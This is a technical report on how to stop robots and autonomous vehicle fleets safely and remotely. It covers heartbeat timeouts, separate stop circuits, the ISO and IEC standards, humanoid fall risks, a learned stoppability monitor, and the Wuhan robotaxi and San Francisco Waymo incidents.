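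A crowded network can also interrupt the supervisor's video while the heartbeat continues. The video in Luxembourg used 1,376 kilobits a second. Pandey and colleagues describe a system in BMW's factories that guides driverless cars with 150-byte messages ten times a second, which uses only 12 kilobits a second. A message as small as a heartbeat may get through a connection that is too slow for video. The robot then drives on normally while the supervisor sees a frozen image. An operator therefore needs a separate rule for delayed video, such as slowing the robot when its video is more than a second late.

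Robots can keep moving through short interruptions if they slow down first. Suppose an operator wants to tolerate interruptions of up to three seconds. A robot that continues at 1.5 m/s for three seconds and then brakes will travel 5.25 m. If it slows to 0.5 m/s after three missed messages and stops only when the three seconds are up, it will travel about 2.2 m. Most brief interruptions would then delay the robot slightly instead of stopping it.

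Longer gaps in reception are easier to handle before the robot enters them. An operator can map the places where reception regularly fails and use a geofence to keep robots out. If a robot is allowed through a 10 m underpass without contact, nobody can stop it remotely for nearly seven seconds. That may be reasonable if the underpass is empty and the robot's own obstacle detection works, but it is much less so when children are leaving school.

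### The Athena rescue robot's remote stop

Athena is a 50 kg tracked robot that researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt built for disaster sites. It carries a long arm and can reach 1.5 m/s, the same speed as the delivery robot above. In *Athena*, Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) published the robot's full design, including a remote emergency stop whose parts cost about €83.

The person testing the robot carries a handheld transmitter with a twist-to-release stop button. A second button releases the stop, and a third triggers a soft stop that leaves the power on. The transmitter sends the state of the stop button 20 times a second over both Bluetooth Low Energy and ESP-NOW, a short-range protocol, and about nine times a second over LoRa, a slower, long-range type of radio. It also sends any change of state immediately. Every message contains the current state, so the same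 messages serve as both stop command and heartbeat, and if a stop command is lost, another follows within a fraction of a second.

Bluetooth and ESP-NOW share one radio, while LoRa has its own, so interference on the shared radio could block two of the three connections at once. If none of the three delivers a message for 300 milliseconds, the robot stops.

That timeout is much stricter for LoRa than for the other connections. At their rate of 20 messages a second, 300 milliseconds covers about six messages. LoRa sends only nine a second, so two losses in a row are enough to stop the robot. If LoRa were the only working connection and lost 1% of its messages independently, Athena would make about three false stops an hour.

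A separate circuit board on the robot controls the power to the motors. The receiver must hold an electrical signal high to keep the motors on, so they lose power if the receiver fails or its cable comes loose. Buttons on the arm can also cut the power through a wire, even if the board's processor has crashed.

Fabian and colleagues switched the stop state 1,000 times in each of five settings:

| Setting | Average delay | Longest delay |
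|---|---|---|
| Clear view, 12 m | 8 ms | 29 ms |
| Behind a pillar, 3 m | 8 ms | 113 ms |
| Through a glass door, 12 m | 8 ms | 62 ms |
| Through a stone wall, 12 m | 33 ms | 128 ms |
| LoRa only, clear view, 12 m | 249 ms | 268 ms |

They timed the release of the stop rather than the stop itself, because voltage left in the circuit and the 300-millisecond timeout would have distorted the result. The measured delays therefore cover the radio and the switch, but not the time the tracks take to come to rest. At full speed, Athena would travel about 1 cm during the typical delay and 37 cm with LoRa alone.

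The system has a range of about 20 m with obstacles and more than 70 m without them, which suits a researcher standing near the robot. A supervisor in another city would have to use the mobile network, which has gaps. They could still copy Athena's methods of repeating messages and letting the motors run only while a signal permits it.

### Keeping the stop path separate

Athena's separate board protects the stop command from a crash in the program that drives the robot, which a fast network can't do. If that program also handles stop commands, a crash can disable both functions just when someone most needs to stop the robot. The heartbeat doesn't help if its timer is part of the same program, because the timer freezes too and never runs out. The robot may then keep following the last speed command it received until it hits something.

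*ZeloS* (Bohn, Siebenrock and colleagues, 2025) describes a 69 kg driverless research vehicle of the same name that has two layers of protection against this. In the first layer, a monitoring program called a watchdog stops the vehicle when a wheel unit reports a fault or an important message is late. Each wheel unit also stops by itself if commands from the main computer cease. The second layer works independently of the first and removes all driving force from the motors. A certified wireless emergency stop or a switch on the vehicle can trigger it.

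Bohn and colleagues put these protections close to the motors so that other researchers can replace the planning software without affecting them. Delivery companies that regularly update their robots' learned controller have the same reason to keep the stop path separate. The stop path can then stay unchanged, so the operator doesn't have to prove after every update that the stop still works, though it should still test the stop path with the new software.

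The drawback of separation is that a simple circuit has no information about the robot's surroundings, so it can't steer away from a tram line. It may also let the robot coast if it only removes power from the motors. If rolling resistance slowed it at 0.2 m/s², the robot in the example would take 5.6 m to stop instead of 0.75 m. A sensible arrangement is to command a controlled stop through the driving software first, then have the separate circuit apply the brakes and cut power if the wheels are still turning after, say, two seconds.

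### Standards for wireless stops

Two international standards cover most of this topic for machinery. *Safety of machinery* (2015), the International Organization for Standardization's standard on emergency stops (ISO 13850), sets out the older principles. A single human action must start the emergency stop, which has to work at all times and override every other function. The machine must then stay stopped until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset itself must not start the machine.

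A remote stop over a mobile network would struggle to meet the requirement that it work at all times. The robot should therefore stop when it loses contact, and it should keep its physical stop button. FME similarly requires that a wireless control leave the machine's other emergency stops working.

ISO 13850 also requires that people be able to press the button without first considering the consequences. This is easy to satisfy with a fixed arm, but a supervisor who can halt a robot on a tram line has to consider them. The designer would therefore need to decide in advance how the robot responds to a stop command in each kind of place. Under the standard, the emergency stop must also supplement other safeguards and never replace them, which is consistent with the distances calculated above.

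The standard for wireless controls is IEC 62745, *Safety of machinery* (2017). It distinguishes an active stop, triggered by a stop signal (the stop command), from a passive stop, triggered by the absence of a valid signal (the lost heartbeat). A signal is valid only if it passes the receiver's error checks and carries the right address, so a heartbeat meant for another robot doesn't count.

IEC 62745 also limits how often a receiver may accept a corrupted message as genuine. One way to comply is to keep the chance below one in 100 million per message, assuming that interference corrupts one bit in a thousand. Safety functions must meet a further limit, which uses this formula:

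Λ = R × ν × b

Here R is the chance of an undetected error in one message, ν is the number of safety messages an hour, and b is the number of receivers. The result, Λ, must be less than 1% of the rate of dangerous failures allowed for the whole function.

That allowed rate depends on the function's safety integrity level (SIL), the industrial counterpart of the car industry's grades. On average, a SIL 2 safety function must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours, and a SIL 3 function less than once in ten million. For a SIL 2 stop, undetected errors must therefore occur less than once in 100 million hours. If one robot receives ten messages a second, R must be below about 3 in 10 trillion, some 36,000 times stricter than the basic limit per message. If 1,000 robots listen to the same broadcast, R must be 1,000 times smaller again.

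These calculations cover dangerous failures, such as a robot reading a corrupted stop command as permission to continue. They exclude lost messages that lead to a passive stop, which are a nuisance but not dangerous failures. An operator that accepts these false stops can therefore build a dependable stop on an unreliable mobile network.

Neither standard prescribes one integrity level for all machines. IEC 62745 leaves the level to a risk assessment. In the depot study, Pandey and colleagues found that ordinary quality control was enough for the emergency stop on slow vans in an area closed to pedestrians, but that the stop needed grade C on faster vans among people.

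The safety rating of a wireless stop depends on the whole system, including the robot's receiver, wiring and brakes, so a highly rated transmitter is not enough by itself. One manufacturer's instructions, *SIL INFORMATION (IN ENGLISH)*, state that its wireless stop meets SIL 3 only as part of a complete system that also meets SIL 3.

It is less clear how well IEC 62745 fits a supervisor in another city. The standard covers wireless links between an operator's control station and a machine, and its example of a fixed station is one installed on or near the machine. It excludes wireless links that don't involve an operator's control station, so it may not cover a stop that fleet-monitoring software sends automatically. A draft revision, iTeh's *prEN IEC 62745:2025* (2025), focuses on safety-related systems and adds cybersecurity requirements, which matter more when the command crosses a public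 network.

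## Bringing a robot safely to rest

Stopping a robot can hurt someone even when the command arrives in time. A warehouse cart that brakes and stands still is usually harmless, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone nearby. Designers therefore have to choose a safe state for each kind of robot, and sometimes for each task.

### Where different machines can stop

A wheeled warehouse robot is the easiest kind to stop safely. It stays upright without power, its brakes can hold it on a ramp, and trained staff can walk around it. At walking pace it needs about a second to stop. It can usually stop where it is. The main exceptions are places such as fire exits, which an operator can mark on the robot's map so that it clears them before stopping.

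A car in a traffic lane has good brakes too, but other vehicles are coming up behind it. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a car pulling over to the roadside as an example of reaching a minimum risk condition, which this report calls a safe state. A car that brakes gently from 100 km/h, at 3 m/s², needs about nine seconds and 130 m to stop. While braking, it must also steer, watch the next lane and find a gap. If the fault is in its steering or sensors, it may have no better option than to brake where it is.

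A drone must land. From a height of 60 m, descending at 3 m/s takes 20 seconds, and the motors need power throughout.

A robot that is holding something has to keep its grip while the rest of it stops. If a care robot lets go while lifting a patient out of bed, the patient falls, and if it freezes, the patient hangs in the air until help comes. It should lower the patient, which takes five seconds for half a metre at 0.1 m/s, and release its grip only when a carer confirms that the patient is supported. No single rule for what a gripper does when the power fails is right in every case, because a gripper that stays closed without power would protect this patient but would also keep hold of a worker's trapped hand.

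Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that engineers should approve a robot's "exit states" in advance, so that withdrawing its permission to work triggers the correct response. This seems right for remote stops too, because a supervisor watching a video feed may not know whether the pan in the robot's hand is hot. The robot's software therefore has to select the exit state using its information about the task.

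### RAND's order of priorities

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, proposes a general rule that a malfunctioning robot should avoid people first and critical infrastructure second. Third, it should reach a safe place to wait for repair, such as the corner of a room, the side of a road or a landing area. A ground robot in a crowded square can stand still until there is a clear path, but a drone can't, so it should find somewhere safe to land or, failing that, somewhere to crash without killing anyone or destroying critical infrastructure.

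A 5 kg drone is hovering 60 m above the middle of a crowd that fills a circle 100 m across. If its motors work, then under RAND's priorities it should clearly fly to the edge of the crowd, which takes five seconds at 10 m/s, continue a little farther, and then descend for 20 seconds. This delays the stop, but a supervisor who ordered the drone to land immediately would bring it down on people.

If all the motors fail, the drone has no such choice. Ignoring air resistance, it falls for 3.5 seconds and hits the ground at about 34 m/s. Even if it was already flying toward the edge at 10 m/s, it comes down 35 m from the centre, still 15 m inside the crowd. A rule to avoid people gives no guidance when people are everywhere the drone can reach.

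A parachute that slowed the drone to 5 m/s would reduce the energy of the impact by about 98%. Under a strict ranking, landing with the parachute and landing without it fail the first test equally, although the former might bruise somebody and the latter would probably kill them. A designer has to consider both how many people the drone might hit and how hard it would hit them.

The ranking also puts people ahead of infrastructure, however small the risk to people. A drone that could land in a nearly empty car park would have to crash into an unstaffed electricity substation instead. If that cut the power to a hospital, it could endanger far more people than the car park landing. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals would involve trade-offs in practice. Their order works as a default, but an operator can avoid most of these dilemmas by planning the flight. At this height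 and speed, a drone that stays more than 35 m from the crowd, plus a margin for wind, won't fall on it.

### Why a humanoid cannot simply switch off

Carole Franklin directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), an American trade association. She distinguishes statically stable robots, which stay upright without power, from dynamically stable ones, which must keep correcting their balance. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports her view that safety standards for dynamically stable robots must address new dangers, such as a fall when the power fails. Aaron Prather of ASTM International, another standards organisation, told MIT Technology Review that the usual method of pressing a red button to cut the power doesn't work for a humanoid, because it will probably fall and may create a greater danger.

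Digit, a humanoid that the American company Agility Robotics builds for warehouses and factories, is 1.8 m tall and weighs 65 kg. A rigid pole of that height, released two degrees off vertical, hits the floor in about 1.6 seconds with its top moving at 7 m/s. A robot whose knees fold would land sooner but less hard. At a trade fair in March 2025, a Digit moving boxes collapsed face down on the concrete and dropped the container it was carrying. Briefly's *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots* reports that the roboticist Rodney Brooks was "way too close" to a Digit when it fell several years ago, and has not dared to approach a walking one since.

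Losing contact is also more dangerous for a humanoid. A wheeled robot can cut its power when the heartbeat stops, but a humanoid that does so falls over. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that when Digit's safety controller was outside the robot, communication faults could make it fall. The company later built a separate safety computer into Digit and added a category 1 stop, so the robot comes to a controlled stop before losing power, including when it loses contact.

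Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told MIT Technology Review that the robot has a set time to reach a safe state. It might drop whatever it is carrying and get down on all fours before switching off. The newsletter FutureParty, quoting The Information, describes Digit as crouching when it detects a possible danger and lying curled up when it powers off. Dropping the load is a reasonable way to avoid a fall if the robot is carrying a plastic container, but not if it is carrying a pan of hot oil.

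A slow stop is also wrong for an arm that is pressing against someone. Velagapudi gives the example of the throat, where a blow with a fraction of the force needed to carry a 15 kg bag could cause serious injury. A humanoid could stop pushing with its arms at once while its legs keep it balanced. Agility does not yet rely on Digit's controlled stop alone to protect workers, and keeps its deployed robots behind barriers. The company intends the next version of Digit to work in the same space as people, at a safe distance.

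Once a humanoid has fallen, it no longer needs power for balance, so its software should detect the fall and cut power to the motors unless they are holding something that must not drop. Mint's *All alone with a robot* reports that a humanoid at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing lost its remote connection during a demonstration, collapsed on its back and kept moving. Staff had to pin it down to switch it off.

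### A standard for robots that need power to stand

Existing international standards leave a gap for balancing robots in industrial settings. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving around. The standard for service robots does not apply in industrial settings. ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill the gap.

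In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was a committee draft under consultation. If the committee reaches consensus, the text becomes a draft International Standard, which at least 75% of the voting member bodies must approve (ISO, 2026). The member bodies then vote again on the final draft. ISO approved the project in May 2025 and, according to ZDNet Korea, aims to publish around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are involved.

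The draft covers robots on legs or wheels that could become unstable without power, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a humanoid that serves customers in a shop. It also excludes dangerous loads such as molten metal, and robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely. Prather told the Deccan Herald that humanoids are not inherently unsafe but need clear guidelines, particularly as they move beyond workplaces where people have training.

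Federico Vicentini, head of product safety at Boston Dynamics, chairs the ISO working group. He told MIT Technology Review that the group wants to standardise the goal and let designers decide how to reach it. One robot could then kneel while another stayed standing, but the group would need a goal that both makers could measure. Rocket Drew reported in The Information that roboticists were divided over how strict the standards should be.

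ISO's public summary of the draft gives no numerical limit for injuries from falls. If the finished standard allowed one severe tipping injury per million operating hours, a fleet of 1,000 humanoids each working ten hours a day could severely injure someone about every 100 days.

Manufacturers would also find it hard to prove that a new robot met such a limit. If injuries happen at random and at a constant rate, a manufacturer needs about three million hours without an injury to be 95% confident that the true rate is low enough. A fleet of 1,000 robots could reach that total in 300 days, but ten robots would need 82 years. Manufacturers would probably have to estimate how often their robots fall and how often a fall injures someone. Barriers make a fall less likely to injure someone, so the same robot could meet the limit in a fenced area and exceed it in an open aisle.

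### Would the robot survive the stop?

Even a well-designed stopping manoeuvre can fail if it starts at the wrong moment. Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens tried to predict whether a humanoid would stop safely from its current posture and motion. They used a Unitree G1, which is a little over four feet tall, and had it pick up an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another area and release it.

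When a stop begins, a fixed program called the fallback controller takes over from the program doing the task. It tries to stand the robot on both feet with its arms in a set posture. The fallback controller has no information about the robot's surroundings, so it may swing an arm into the conveyor during this movement. Once the robot is standing, operators can take further steps, such as attaching a support harness, before they switch off the power, according to *Knowing Their Limits* from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute.

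Sun and colleagues count a stop as successful if the robot reaches the standing position within a time limit without falling, hitting anything it shouldn't, or forcing a joint past its limit. If x is the robot's state when the stop begins, its stoppability is:

V(x) = P(robot reaches the standing position in time and without failure | stop begins at x)

The robot can stop safely from x if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold, α. The result depends on both the robot and the fallback controller, since a better controller might succeed from more states.

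Calculating V(x) exactly is impractical for a robot with so many moving joints, so Sun and colleagues trained a neural network, the monitor, to estimate it. They recorded the robot at work, loaded individual moments from the recordings into a simulator, and triggered the fallback controller there. They labeled each simulated stop 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The monitor learns from many such labels how likely a stop is to succeed from similar states. Collecting the labels on a physical robot would be slow, because nobody can simply put it back into the middle of a stride, and failed stops could damage it.

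A robot can stop safely at most moments of ordinary walking, and the monitor learns little from them. The team's method, PRISM, first trains a monitor on three runs and finds the kinds of states the monitor predicts worst. It then takes many samples of those states from three new runs and fewer of other states, retrains the monitor, and repeats the process.

### What the monitor got right and wrong

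In simulation, the first monitor correctly identified 93.8% of the safe states and 70.0% of the unsafe ones. After 17 more rounds, these figures rose to 94.3% and 87.9%. A monitor trained on evenly spaced samples from the same number of runs did about as well, but needed 12,564 labelled states instead of 7,339. With a similar number of labels, evenly spaced sampling identified only 78.3% of unsafe states.

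Worryingly, about 29% of the evenly sampled states in simulation were labelled unsafe to stop from, as were 35% of those recorded from the physical robot. In a typical unsafe stop, the legs stayed still and the upper body hit something. Under China's humanoid standard, as Robotics & Automation News (2026) describes it, robots that lose their connection should default to a safe state, such as freezing in place or slowly lowering their arms. The G1's collisions suggest that even lowering the arms safely requires some knowledge of what is beneath them.

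Sun and colleagues then tested the monitor on five new runs of the physical G1. It identified 94.1% of unsafe states but only 70.0% of safe ones. If 35% of states are unsafe, the monitor would flag about 524 of every 1,000 states, including 195 safe ones, and miss about 21 unsafe ones. A robot that stopped at every warning would get little work done. The labels came from simulated stops, so the test doesn't show how often the physical robot would have stopped safely.

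After a warning that a stop is likely to fail, the supervisor faces a difficult choice between ordering one anyway and waiting. If the robot is reaching over a conveyor and nobody is in danger, it may be better to let it withdraw its arm first. Sun and colleagues suggest developing a recovery program that would return the robot to a state from which it can stop safely. If the robot is crushing someone's hand, though, waiting could be worse than a collision. At present the monitor is designed to inform a human controller, who can weigh these risks if there is time.

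When the team increased floor friction in simulation, the share of unsafe states that the monitor identified fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. A robot whose feet cannot slip slightly can tip over when it brakes hard. A monitor trained on a smooth factory floor may therefore be less reliable on rubber matting.

At its strictest setting, the monitor identified 99.4% of unsafe states in simulation but only 62% of safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that accuracy above 99% satisfies SIL 2, the safety integrity level discussed earlier for wireless stops. This claim is weak because SIL 2 allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours of continuous use. At this accuracy, a monitor that faced one unsafe state an hour would miss one about every 160 hours. The reported thresholds also need clarifying, because lowering α made the monitor stricter, while the team's definition implies that it should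 become more lenient.

The times in this table are rough estimates for the examples above. Agility has not published the time limit it gives Digit.

| Robot | Safe state | Time needed | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled warehouse robot | Standing still with its brakes on | About 1 second at walking pace | Blocks an aisle or exit |
| Driverless car at 100 km/h | Parked off the traffic lane | At least 9 seconds, plus time to find a space | Another vehicle hits it as it slows |
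| Drone at 60 m | On the ground, away from people | 20 seconds, plus the flight to a clear area | Falls on someone if its motors fail |
| Humanoid | Standing in a harness, or down on the floor, with power off | Probably several seconds | Falls or hits someone while stopping |
| Robot lifting a patient | Patient lowered and supported, grip released | About 5 seconds, plus time for a carer to arrive | Patient falls or remains suspended if power fails |
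| Robot carrying a hot load | Load set down level on a suitable surface | Depends on the distance to that surface | Spills or burns someone on the way |

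## Deciding how many robots to stop

Parking at the kerb can be safe for one driverless car but unsafe for 500 at once, because there may not be enough space for them all. An operator that finds a dangerous fault therefore has to decide how many robots to stop. The usual choices are one robot, every robot in an area, every robot running a certain software version, or the whole fleet.

### Matching the stop to the fault

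If one robot misbehaves on several streets while others with the same software drive those streets normally, the fault is probably in that robot, such as a muddy camera or a worn brake. A fault like that is no reason to stop the other robots.

If robots with different software all struggle on the same few streets, the cause is more likely to be local, such as ice or broken traffic lights. The operator can then use a geofence to clear those streets and leave the rest of the fleet working.

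Every robot running a faulty update has the fault. In the earlier example, an update to 200 delivery robots probably caused a rise in hard bumps, so the operator should stop all 200, including the 185 that haven't hit anything.

Two causes can also combine. Suppose the operator counts these hard bumps per 1,000 hours of driving:

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Dry city | 2 | 2 |
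| Snowy city | 2 | 9 |

The trouble occurs only when updated robots operate in snow, so the operator needs to stop only the updated robots in the snowy city. It should also withdraw the update from the robots in the dry city before it snows there.

A fleet-wide stop makes sense when the fault is in something every robot shares, such as a map or a central server, or when an intruder may be able to command the robots. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) calls the underlying problem correlated failure, in which every vehicle fails in the same way at the same time.

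An operator can rarely tell from the first incident how many robots to stop, because a single collision is consistent with all four explanations. An operator of pavement robots can reasonably stop too many and release most of them an hour later, but stopping too many cars in traffic can itself cause collisions.

### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, people in Wuhan, China, began reporting to police that driverless taxis had stopped in the middle of roads and could not move. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu. A traffic police officer said that the outage affected at least 100 of them, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, so perhaps a tenth of its fleet there stopped. Some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads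 with traffic passing on both sides.

Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) describes how one passenger, Lu Guanggu, was stranded when his car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Customer service didn't answer his repeated calls. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car said the cause was a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing so close. The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded, and a trip of about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. 김's *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (2026) reports that the emergency call function did not work properly in some other cars.

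The police reported no injuries, though videos showed other vehicles running into some of the stopped cars from behind.

Police attributed the outage to a "system failure" the next day and said they were still investigating. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with the company's servers than suffered a fault in their driving software. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days later, presents this as fact and adds that the lost connection triggered a fallback that stopped the cars where they were. If so, the Wuhan outage was a large-scale lost-heartbeat stop. But neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause by 24 July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

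China suspended new permits in response to the Baidu outage, according to unnamed sources in *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Reuters could not verify the report when it published *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*. The freeze kept companies from adding robotaxis, starting new tests or expanding to new cities. Regulators also suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan, while its rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing services running. Regulators thus also chose how much to stop, halting one company in one city and pausing growth across the industry. They finished an industry-wide review in late June, and some cities gradually began issuing permits again. From early July, Wuhan residents posted pictures of Baidu's cars back on the streets, some with safety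 drivers inside.

The cars in Wuhan stopped because of a failure, not a remote command, so the incident does not show how reliably a stop command would work. But a fleet-wide order to stop in place would have left them in the same positions, with the same danger from passing traffic. The passengers also all needed help at once, and few companies have enough staff to provide that.

### When stopping 500 cars is worth it

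Suppose an operator discovers a software fault in 500 cars driving in traffic. If each car that stops in its lane has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being in a collision, stopping them all would cause an expected 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 collisions. The operator could instead give the cars ten more minutes, enough for all of them to park safely, but this would allow up to 500 × 1/6 hour, or about 83 vehicle-hours, of driving with the fault.

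Stopping in the lane prevents more collisions than it causes only if the fault causes more than 0.5 ÷ 83 = 0.006 collisions per vehicle-hour, or about one per 170 vehicle-hours. More generally, if p is the chance of a collision from each stop, T is the driving time avoided, and r is the rate of collisions from the fault, the operator should stop the cars when:

r > p ÷ T

The number of cars cancels out, so a fleet of 50 has the same threshold as a fleet of 500 as long as p stays the same. In practice, p probably rises with the number of cars, because stopped cars block one another and delay the crews who come to move them.

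| Where cars stop | Chance of a collision per stop | Driving avoided | Stop if the fault causes more than one collision per |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the lane | 1 in 1,000 | 10 minutes | 170 vehicle-hours |
| At the roadside | 1 in 10,000 | 10 minutes | 1,700 vehicle-hours |
| In the lane | 1 in 1,000 | 5 hours | 5,000 vehicle-hours |
| At the roadside | 1 in 10,000 | 5 hours | 50,000 vehicle-hours |

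The operator would easily notice a fault at the first threshold, because 500 cars would have about three collisions an hour. If the operator has seen only one collision in 5,000 vehicle-hours, it has little reason to stop all the cars at once in traffic, but good reason to bring them to the roadside if they would otherwise drive for another five hours.

The assumed risk of 1 in 1,000 may be too low. If other vehicles hit even two of the 100 cars in Wuhan, the risk was 1 in 50 per car. At that risk, stopping cars in their lanes to save ten minutes would be justified only if the fault caused more than one collision per eight vehicle-hours. The risk also grows the longer a car stands in traffic, and some passengers in Wuhan waited nearly two hours.

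This calculation treats all collisions as equally bad. If the fault makes cars drive into pedestrians, while stopped cars mostly suffer dented bumpers, the operator should give the collisions with pedestrians much more weight. At five times the weight, the first threshold becomes one collision per 830 vehicle-hours.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer.

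According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, the first lights failed at about noon, and the cars had little trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and hurried to park its cars or call them back to their depots. It had begun doing this at about 3 pm because of power cuts at its own buildings.

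Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the Commission's definition of a car being unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops were due to ordinary congestion or other drivers' behaviour.

In its account of a 2 March hearing, the city's transportation authority reported that "over 1500" robotaxis stalled (SFCTA, 2026). This seems to confuse stops with cars. Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that city officials at the same hearing cited nearly 1,600 stoppages.

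The effects on emergency services are less open to dispute. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Crews had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo apologised at the hearing but declined to tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

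The trouble came from one part of the city and a shared queue of requests for help, not from a common defect that made the cars dangerous everywhere. An early stop limited to that area would therefore have fit the evidence. Waymo took 55 minutes to suspend service after requests surged. It now has an alert for sudden rises in requests, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer.

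A worse disaster could make that fix useless. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith notes that if a power cut took down all wireless communication, the cars could not receive remote help. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor, argued that regulators should demand "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

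In May 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it planned to protect riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its response teams, measures for limiting disruption and messages to riders. The staff approved Waymo's expansion in August, according to the Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, but the staff ruled the objection out of scope because the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars can drive safely.

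### Closing off part of a warehouse

Warehouses have a simpler version of the same problem. A fallen box or a faulty robot can trigger an emergency stop for every vehicle in the building. In *No Need to Stop the Fleet*, Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen (2026) propose closing off a rectangular "dead zone" around the box or faulty robot instead. Any robot already inside must stay there, because it may be faulty too. Robots whose planned paths avoid the zone carry on.

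The remaining robots are those whose paths cross the zone. Under the basic strategy, each one keeps driving until it enters the zone, then stops. This strategy is easy to prove safe because no robot outside the zone leaves its planned path, but it stops healthy robots. Under the escape strategy, a robot follows its path to the edge of the zone, goes around it counterclockwise, and rejoins its path on the other side.

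A detour puts a robot behind schedule, or occasionally ahead of it, so it could run into another robot that is on time. Ogorelysheva and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the robots always plan to stay at least this far apart:

d = 2P + 1

P is the number of cells in the ring around the zone. An escaping robot is never more than P cells from where it would have been, so two such robots can close a gap of at most 2P cells. A zone of one cell has a ring of eight, so robots must keep 17 cells apart. For a three-by-three zone, the distance is 33 cells.

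They tested both strategies in simulation on a floor of 50 by 50 cells, with 30 random runs for each arrangement. Each run lasted 1,000 time steps, and the zone appeared between steps 166 and 333. The table gives approximate results for 15 robots.

| Response | Jobs finished, one-cell zone | Jobs finished, nine-cell zone | Jobs lost | Robots lost in the zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every robot | 50 | 50 | 175 | None, but all 15 stand still |
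| Basic strategy | 210 | 210 | 10–16 | 1–2 |
| Escape, proven spacing | 74 | 38 | Almost none | At most 1 |
| Escape, about half that spacing | 120 | 75 | Almost none | At most 1 |
| Escape, about a quarter of it | 160 | 125 | Almost none | At most 1 |

After a system-wide stop, no robot worked again for the rest of the run, while the basic strategy took only one or two robots out of service. Neither the stop nor the dead zone ever ends in the simulation, so the number of jobs lost depends on how long the run lasts. The ratio of jobs lost under the two strategies is more informative. The system-wide stop lost more than ten times as many jobs as the basic strategy.

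Ogorelysheva and colleagues call the full stop the worst performer on every measure, but their figures show an exception. With a nine-cell zone, the proven escape strategy finished 38 jobs and the full stop finished 50. The wide spacing leaves room for only two or three robots on the floor all day, even when nothing goes wrong. It would suit a site where robots are almost irreplaceable, but an ordinary warehouse would do better to lose a robot for an hour occasionally. Reducing the spacing helps, but the tightest version had a collision in 3% of runs with 25 robots.

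The simulated warehouse has no people, forklifts or communication delays. Nothing physically keeps a runaway robot inside its dead zone, so the faulty robot still needs its own remote stop. A dead zone also doesn't help against a bad update, because every robot running the update has the fault, wherever it is.

Some faults justify stopping every warehouse vehicle, but stopping them all instantly can be dangerous. Ogorelysheva and colleagues cite earlier research in which system-wide emergency stops caused further collisions.

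### Stopping in stages

An operator that has to stop a large fleet of cars can often do it in stages. It can first cancel software updates and stop accepting passengers, neither of which leaves a car standing in traffic. It can then send the cars to parking places in batches, and halt a car in its lane only if that car is doing harm. Waymo did something similar in San Francisco after suspending service. It directed its cars to pull over and then returned them to depots "in waves".

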